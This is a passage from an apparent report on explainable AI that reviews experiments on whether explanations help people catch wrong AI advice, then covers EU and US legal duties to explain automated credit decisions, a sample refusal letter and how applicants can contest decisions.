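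Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Compared with advice alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. He concludes that the type does not systematically affect performance, but his data don't support a conclusion that strong. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be clearly worse than feature attributions or somewhat better. His suggestion that an explanation has to fit the task is plausible, but few of the studies were designed to test it.

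### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

An average gain in accuracy does not show whether people caught more errors or simply accepted more answers. The experiment by Palod and colleagues separates the two. They gave 125 people with a high school education problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

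| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

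false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. But in their own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. In a footnote, they attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. However, they assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

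The traces mainly led people to accept more right answers, while their acceptance of wrong ones stayed the same. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 points.

The main text reports no significance tests for these differences. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups would have to exceed roughly 14 points to be significant at the usual level. The true threshold is somewhat higher because each person judged several answers. No difference on wrong answers is that large. The only gains over the baseline near the threshold are on right answers, for the trace (14.6 points) and the one-sided argument (13.6). The two-sided arguments had the best results on wrong answers and are worth testing in a larger trial, but 25 people per group are too few to establish that they work.

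The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is right in a share p of cases, then

correct judgements = p × right answers accepted + (1 − p) × wrong answers rejected

When half of the AI's answers are correct (p = 0.5), people score about 60 per cent with either the reasoning trace or the two-sided arguments. If p were 0.9 and people still accepted correct and incorrect answers at the same respective rates, they would score 72 per cent with the trace and 66 per cent with the two-sided arguments. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would score 90 per cent. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong is good for studying how people detect errors, but it can't show which explanation to use with a system that is nearly always right.

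### Evidence and explanations

Participants in that experiment had little to check the answers against. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims each, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. They could also open two documents that the model had used and check the verdict against them. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

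One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The third group saw text that only repeated the verdict and the percentage. Overall, participants followed 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they followed the model (p = 0.164). They followed 32 per cent of the wrong verdicts with the explanation of certainty, 39 per cent with the explanation of the verdict and 36 per cent with neither.

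People said they used the documents in 67.8 per cent of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8 per cent. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues had put the documents one click away in the same window. In earlier studies, which linked to evidence on other websites, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked.

The researchers conclude that access to evidence allowed people to evaluate the AI successfully, whatever explanation they saw. This is probably right, but the experiment can't show it because every group had the documents. The task also encouraged people to rely on the documents. In a pilot, people read them and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers reworded the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI.

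Evidence can mislead people too. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics, and invented statistics could have persuaded them just as well.

### Experiments with clinicians

Doctors know far more about their cases than online participants do about exam problems or windmills, so they might make better use of explanations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital clinicians, the trial assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without them. The clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

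PSL Hub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. When they saw a deliberately biased model's predictions, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations revealed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians mostly didn't use this sign of bias to correct the diagnosis.

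*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which saliency maps added little to the benefit of AI predictions. The surgeons read 25 brain scans alone and were right 82.5 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a saliency map, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies, 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

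A newer experiment had a more encouraging result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, though the interval around the second gain runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

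Part of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its steps and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and that one-case difference could account for up to 5 percentage points of the gain. The step-by-step format still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But it had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. This restriction also removed the cases in which the format could matter most.

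Spitzer and colleagues write that explaining the reasoning helps physicians to spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4 per cent of the time and the plain version 30.6 per cent. When the third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, had a wrong top diagnosis and explanation, they gave that diagnosis 80 per cent of the time. Doctors are trained to compare possible diagnoses, but the list may have looked like a comparison that somebody had already made.

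Other studies have had better results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. In some tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation of the AI's error led them to the right answer. So explanations can help people catch mistakes, but developers can't assume that theirs will.

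### Why explanations so often add little

One account is that explanations persuade people, because a fluent argument makes an answer look well founded whether or not it is. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for the psychological steps involved. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was wrong half the time, and 102 of the participants also saw SHAP values. Over 12 cars, people gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice 1.0 times on average, and corrected a mistake by following right advice 0.6 times.

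The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it transparent also tended to think it competent and hold it responsible for the outcome, and those people gave up correct judgements more often. However, the researchers randomised only the explanations, so the other links are associations between survey answers and behaviour. People filled in the survey after the task, so some may have rated the AI highly because they had already followed it. The direct correlation between seeing an explanation and giving up a correct judgement was weak (0.105) and could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

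A second account is that explanations take effort to check, so people skip the checking or let the explanation replace it. The fact-checking study supports this, since 83 per cent of people who saw no real explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that saw one. A review cited in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* found that confusing or demanding explanations could leave clinicians' trust unchanged or reduce it.

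The third account is probably the most important for decisions like the bank's. An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong, so an officer who reads only that income took 2 points off the applicant's score cannot tell whether she would have repaid the loan. If the officer also has her payslip, and it shows a different income from the one on the form, the officer can see from the explanation which figure to check. The explanation helps in that case because the officer can compare it with information from outside the model.

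This account also fits the clinical results. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could see that the model had used bone density, but they still had to work out the right diagnosis. Persuasion probably adds to the problem, though the randomised evidence for it in these newer experiments is weaker than the researchers suggest in their summaries.

### Designs that do better

If people need something to check an answer against, a system should supply it. Kim and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model listed sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Warren and colleagues point out that few participants in that line of research opened the sources, and that the researchers had chosen reliable ones. Some of the benefit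 may therefore have come from seeing a reputable source's name, which wouldn't protect people when a real source doesn't support the claim.

Two-sided arguments give people a reason to doubt an answer even when those people have no documents. But a language model asked for objections will produce some even when the answer is correct, which can lead people to reject correct answers. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted correct answers 67.7 per cent of the time with two-sided arguments and 75.0 per cent of the time with the reasoning trace.

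Another approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Matschak and colleagues recommend this, along with asking people to justify any change of mind, but they tested neither safeguard. Their participants judged each car first and still gave up correct judgements. General warnings may not be enough either. Palod and colleagues report that Bo and colleagues tried several ways of discouraging over-reliance on language models, which reduced over-reliance but did not make people's reliance more appropriate.

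A sensible screen for the lending officer would show the income and savings that the formula used next to the payslip and bank statement they came from. It could also give the strongest reason to approve and the strongest reason to refuse. The bank should test this screen against showing only the formula's advice, using past applications with the usual share of errors, and report how often officers followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. It should also compare the officers with the formula alone, since the officers may do worse.

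The bank will have trouble finding the wrong refusals for such a test because it knows whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. To find out, it would have to lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses to learn when its officers should overrule the formula.

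## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Once the bank has an explanation that has passed its tests, it has to write to the applicant. Several laws set some of what the letter must contain, and they differ in when they apply and how much they require.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, Article 22 generally lets the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble.

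In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The information it did provide was apparently false, since it showed her as having very good credit.

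The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It added that a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. A firm that thinks the information includes a trade secret must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

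An earlier ruling, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores but does not lend. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, contrasts this with the simpler test in the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) of the directive applies whenever assessing someone's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, so it also covers cases where a lending officer consults the formula and then decides for herself. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and request a review. The directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

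Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. Anyone whom the decision significantly and adversely affects can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. According to Günther and colleagues, the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. Stand-alone systems include those used for credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

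Article 86 is not among the postponed articles, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The right may therefore already apply, although it depends on a high-risk category whose main duties have not yet begun. An organisation would be unwise to refuse a request because of the postponement. The start date may not matter for loans, since Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't cover credit scoring because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The date matters more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected partly because of an AI ranking.

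In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The commentary allows the lender to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants. Both methods use feature shares, with different baselines. For the bank's formula, both averages are 0 on income and savings, so both methods put income first and savings second. The lender need not state what income would have been enough.

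The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific, accurate reasons even if their models are complex. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 under new leadership, so a lender should check that a circular is still in effect before citing it. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies with or without the guidance.

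| Law | When it applies | What the bank must explain | What suits the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A computer alone makes a significant decision, and the person asks | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Her recorded figures, the formula in words and a counterfactual |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing plays a part in assessing creditworthiness, and the person asks | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | The same, plus how much weight the officer gave the score |
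| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation relies on a listed high-risk system, and no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An account of which steps the system and the staff each took |
| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit | Specific principal reasons | Feature shares, with a suitable baseline |

If the model were opaque, the bank would tell her how much each feature contributed to the decision instead of describing the formula in words. It would first check those contributions by changing the inputs. A global explanation of the model would not show why it made the decision in her case.

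### A notice for the refused applicant

The applicant can't use standard deviations, so the bank has to convert them to money. Suppose applicants have an average income of €35,000 and average savings of €10,000, and that one standard deviation is €10,000 of income or €4,000 of savings. Her income is then €25,000 and her savings are €8,000. The bank could write:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer formula made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The formula used the yearly income of €25,000 and the savings of €8,000 that you gave on your application form. We also hold your postcode, but the formula does not use it. We use income and savings because our past borrowers repaid more often when they had more of each. The formula compares you with our average applicant, who earns €35,000 and has savings of €10,000. It adds one point for every €5,000 of income or €4,000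 of savings above that average, and removes one point for the same amounts below it. You lost 2 points for income and half a point for savings, for a total of −2.5, and we approve totals of 0 or more. We would have approved you with an income of €37,500 and the same savings, with savings of €18,000 and the same income, or with an income of €35,000 and savings of €10,000. If either figure is wrong, or if we should know something else about your finances, you can tell us, and a member of staff who has the power to change the decision will look at your application again. You do not need to reach the amounts above to ask for this. If you apply again before 30 June 2027, we will use the same formula. More income or savings will always help, but if one falls, you will need more of the other. For example, if your savings fall by €2,000, you will need €2,500 more in income. These amounts show what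 our formula requires, not that you would have failed to repay.

The notice gives her the recorded figures so that she can compare them with her payslip and bank statement. The sentence about past borrowers justifies the choice of features and needs its own evidence. If a lending officer made the decision, the notice would need a different first paragraph and the officer's own reasons.

### What the reader may conclude

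The last paragraph of the notice follows the idea of an explanation card. Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also state which conclusions it supports and which it doesn't, so that the reader doesn't need expertise to work this out.

Their card for the German applicant with no savings starts with the advice and the condition about checking accounts described earlier. It adds that any larger amount of savings will also work, and that his housing and other credit make no difference. It warns that a change in his job or number of dependents could lead to another refusal. Finally, it says the same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings.

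That last part also suggests that the tree uses age, which the applicant might want to challenge. An ordinary counterfactual about savings would not have revealed this.

The provider has to calculate the limits for each case, but software can then insert them into a standard text. Each explanation method and each group of readers needs its own card. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings. Their card for doctors, which includes a plot and an error band, is also much harder to read than the loan card.

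### Changing the next decision or overturning this one

The applicant may accept the refusal and want to qualify next time (recourse), or she may think the bank got it wrong and want to challenge it (contestation). Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that explanations for the two purposes usually need to cite different features. Advice for next time leaves out things she cannot change, such as her race or age, but a challenge often depends on them, because a lender may not be allowed to count them against her. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes. The bank's incentives also differ, since it gains from helping her qualify but may lose money or face a claim if she finds its mistake.

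Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask when the bank's own standards would require it to reverse a refusal. They distinguish two ways the refusal could be wrong. The applicant might in fact have repaid the loan, or her true details might have put her chance of repaying above the bank's cut-off although the model estimated it below. They prove that common explanation methods do not establish either. Even when an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, it shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near her case.

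The erratic tree model from the section on counterfactuals illustrates this. It refuses someone with an income of 0.5 and savings of −0.5, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her with an income of 0.3. Earning less should not help, but the refusal may be right and the approval at 0.3 may be the mistake, because it came from a few past borrowers who happened to repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal:

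- **Wrong data.** If the applicant earns €37,500 and a clerk typed €25,000, the bank's own formula would have approved her. She needs to see the recorded figures and to be able to try a limited number of other inputs.
- **Overlooked evidence.** She may have a signed contract for a better-paid job, which the formula cannot take into account. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions based on ideal predictions are wrong no more often, on average, when they use additional evidence. Since the bank's formula is often wrong about who will repay, other evidence could matter a great deal. However, the bank has no model for that evidence, so she has to argue for its importance herself.
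- **Conflicting models.** The bank may have had several equally good models to choose from, some of which would have approved her.

The argument from conflicting models is the weakest of the three. Suppose 100 models come out of the same selection process, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse her. If approval is right, 70 of them are wrong, and if refusal is right, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore misjudges her with a probability of at least

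min(share that approve, share that refuse) = 30%

This figure describes the bank's way of picking a model. It isn't the probability that this refusal is wrong. Because the smaller share can never exceed half, it also cannot show on its own that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. Models also tend to disagree about people close to the cut-off, where either decision is defensible. The disagreement seems a good reason for a member of staff to review the case, but not to approve it automatically.

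This argument may help little in the bank's case. Both formulas give the applicant the same score and a refusal, so they give the bank no reason to reverse its decision. The argument could help only the few people whom the formulas treat differently, such as someone with an income of −0.4, savings of 0.9 and a postcode value of −1. The old formula scores this person 0.1 and approves them, while the analyst's scores them −0.2 and refuses them.

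Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to see one's own data is well established, and the right to express a point of view plausibly covers new evidence. The claim about conflicting models is more speculative, because the passages they rely on require firms to minimise errors but do not mention alternative models.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for a challenge

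Huang and Grote make a more favourable case for counterfactuals, partly because they ask only what would be enough to make the bank review a decision, not overturn it. They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. "If you had been white, we would have interviewed you" is about the decision itself rather than an error in a nearby case, and it can be enough to demand a review.

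A real example is Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skill service jobs and whose rejection led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. He needed to know whether a better test score would have got him an interview, but he also had to connect the score to his bipolar disorder and show that his condition had little bearing on the work. His earlier job reports helped him show the latter, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have had no such reports.

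An employer could leave out the counterfactual that matters and send only harmless ones. Even an honest employer would have many to check, because a model might still reject a black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. Five such characteristics give 31 combinations. Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system.

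The limit protects other people's data and the firm's model. If the bank returned scores, the applicant could work out the whole formula from her own case and three more queries. A case worker would also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable. For errors in the data, they recommend that the bank show people their records and ask whether the records are correct, which is much cheaper than providing counterfactuals.

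### Whether to explain or justify

Górski argues that a bank should give a consumer legal and factual reasons that she can act on or dispute, rather than an explanation of its scoring model. Developers designed methods such as SHAP for their own use, and lawyers who saw the output of such methods found it unlike anything they worked with. Górski compares the bank to a judge, who is expected to set out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them, but not to report which neurons fired during the decision. A Polish court also cannot simply state that an expert witness settled the matter, and Górski thinks a bank should likewise not justify a decision just by citing its scoring system.

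Weights and shares don't fully explain a decision. An applicant who is told "Income took off 2 points" does not learn why the bank may use her income or whether its cut-off is reasonable. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information, and she can't judge from the arithmetic whether the bank has done so.

But a justification, such as the bank's records on borrowers from poor postcodes, can be persuasive without describing the decision. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. That would make it easy to produce good reasons for any decision, including a mistaken one. The Court's phrase "actually applied" should rule out a letter that contains only such reasons. The bank should explain what the formula did and then, separately,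 justify using it.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Explanations can make people less likely to challenge a decision. In a study from UCD Smurfit School, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, a second learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On seven-point scales, confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, while emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. The intention to appeal was 5.26 among people given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

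The researchers found that people's sense of being treated with respect by the court accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Courts have good reason to want people to feel respected. But the group that learned only how the AI worked became less inclined to appeal, even though they had no information about whether the ruling in their own case was right.

An explanation that discourages appeals saves everyone time and money if the ruling is right, but makes a wrong ruling less likely to be corrected. Suppose 100 of the bank's refusals are wrong and half of the people affected would normally challenge them. If a reassuring letter cuts that to 40 per cent, 60 wrong refusals go unchallenged instead of 50. The experiment measured intentions in an imagined case, where participants had no money at stake and no records to check, so the effect on real appeals could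 be larger or smaller.

A bank could test its refusal letters by giving each participant a fictional payslip and a letter, with the wrong income in half of the letters. A good letter would lead more people to challenge the refusals with errors and fewer to challenge the correct ones. Fewer complaints alone wouldn't prove that the letters are good, because a letter could reduce both kinds of challenge just by soothing people.

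### Who holds the records

The applicant can check her income and savings, but not whether the bank used the formula it described. In CK's case, the phone company that refused her relied on a score from another firm, which knew how the score was calculated and apparently gave her false information about it. The SCHUFA ruling helps because it can make the scoring agency answerable. Otherwise, the lender could say it had only received a score, and the agency could say it had only supplied one.

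The Vienna court's appointed expert said that checking Dun & Bradstreet's account would require CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The expert also wanted the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, to test whether the firm really used that rule. Those scores belong to other people, so the court asked whether only an authority or a judge should see them. That division seems sensible, because the applicant needs a short notice she can understand, while an independent person needs the material to check that the notice is true.

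A bank that buys its model may not have that material either. Article 13 of the AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them the information they need to interpret the output. Until that duty starts in December 2027, the bank should write it into its contract with the supplier, along with the right to rerun past cases and to pass explanations on to applicants.

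For each decision, the bank should keep:

- the exact inputs and where each one came from
- the version of the model, its cut-off and the output
- what the staff saw, and what they decided for themselves
- the notice, the settings of any explanation method and the results of the tests

The bank should keep these records, and a working copy of the model, for as long as the applicant can still challenge the refusal. If it has deleted the old model by the time she proves that her income was wrong, nobody can rerun her application to find out what the decision should have been.
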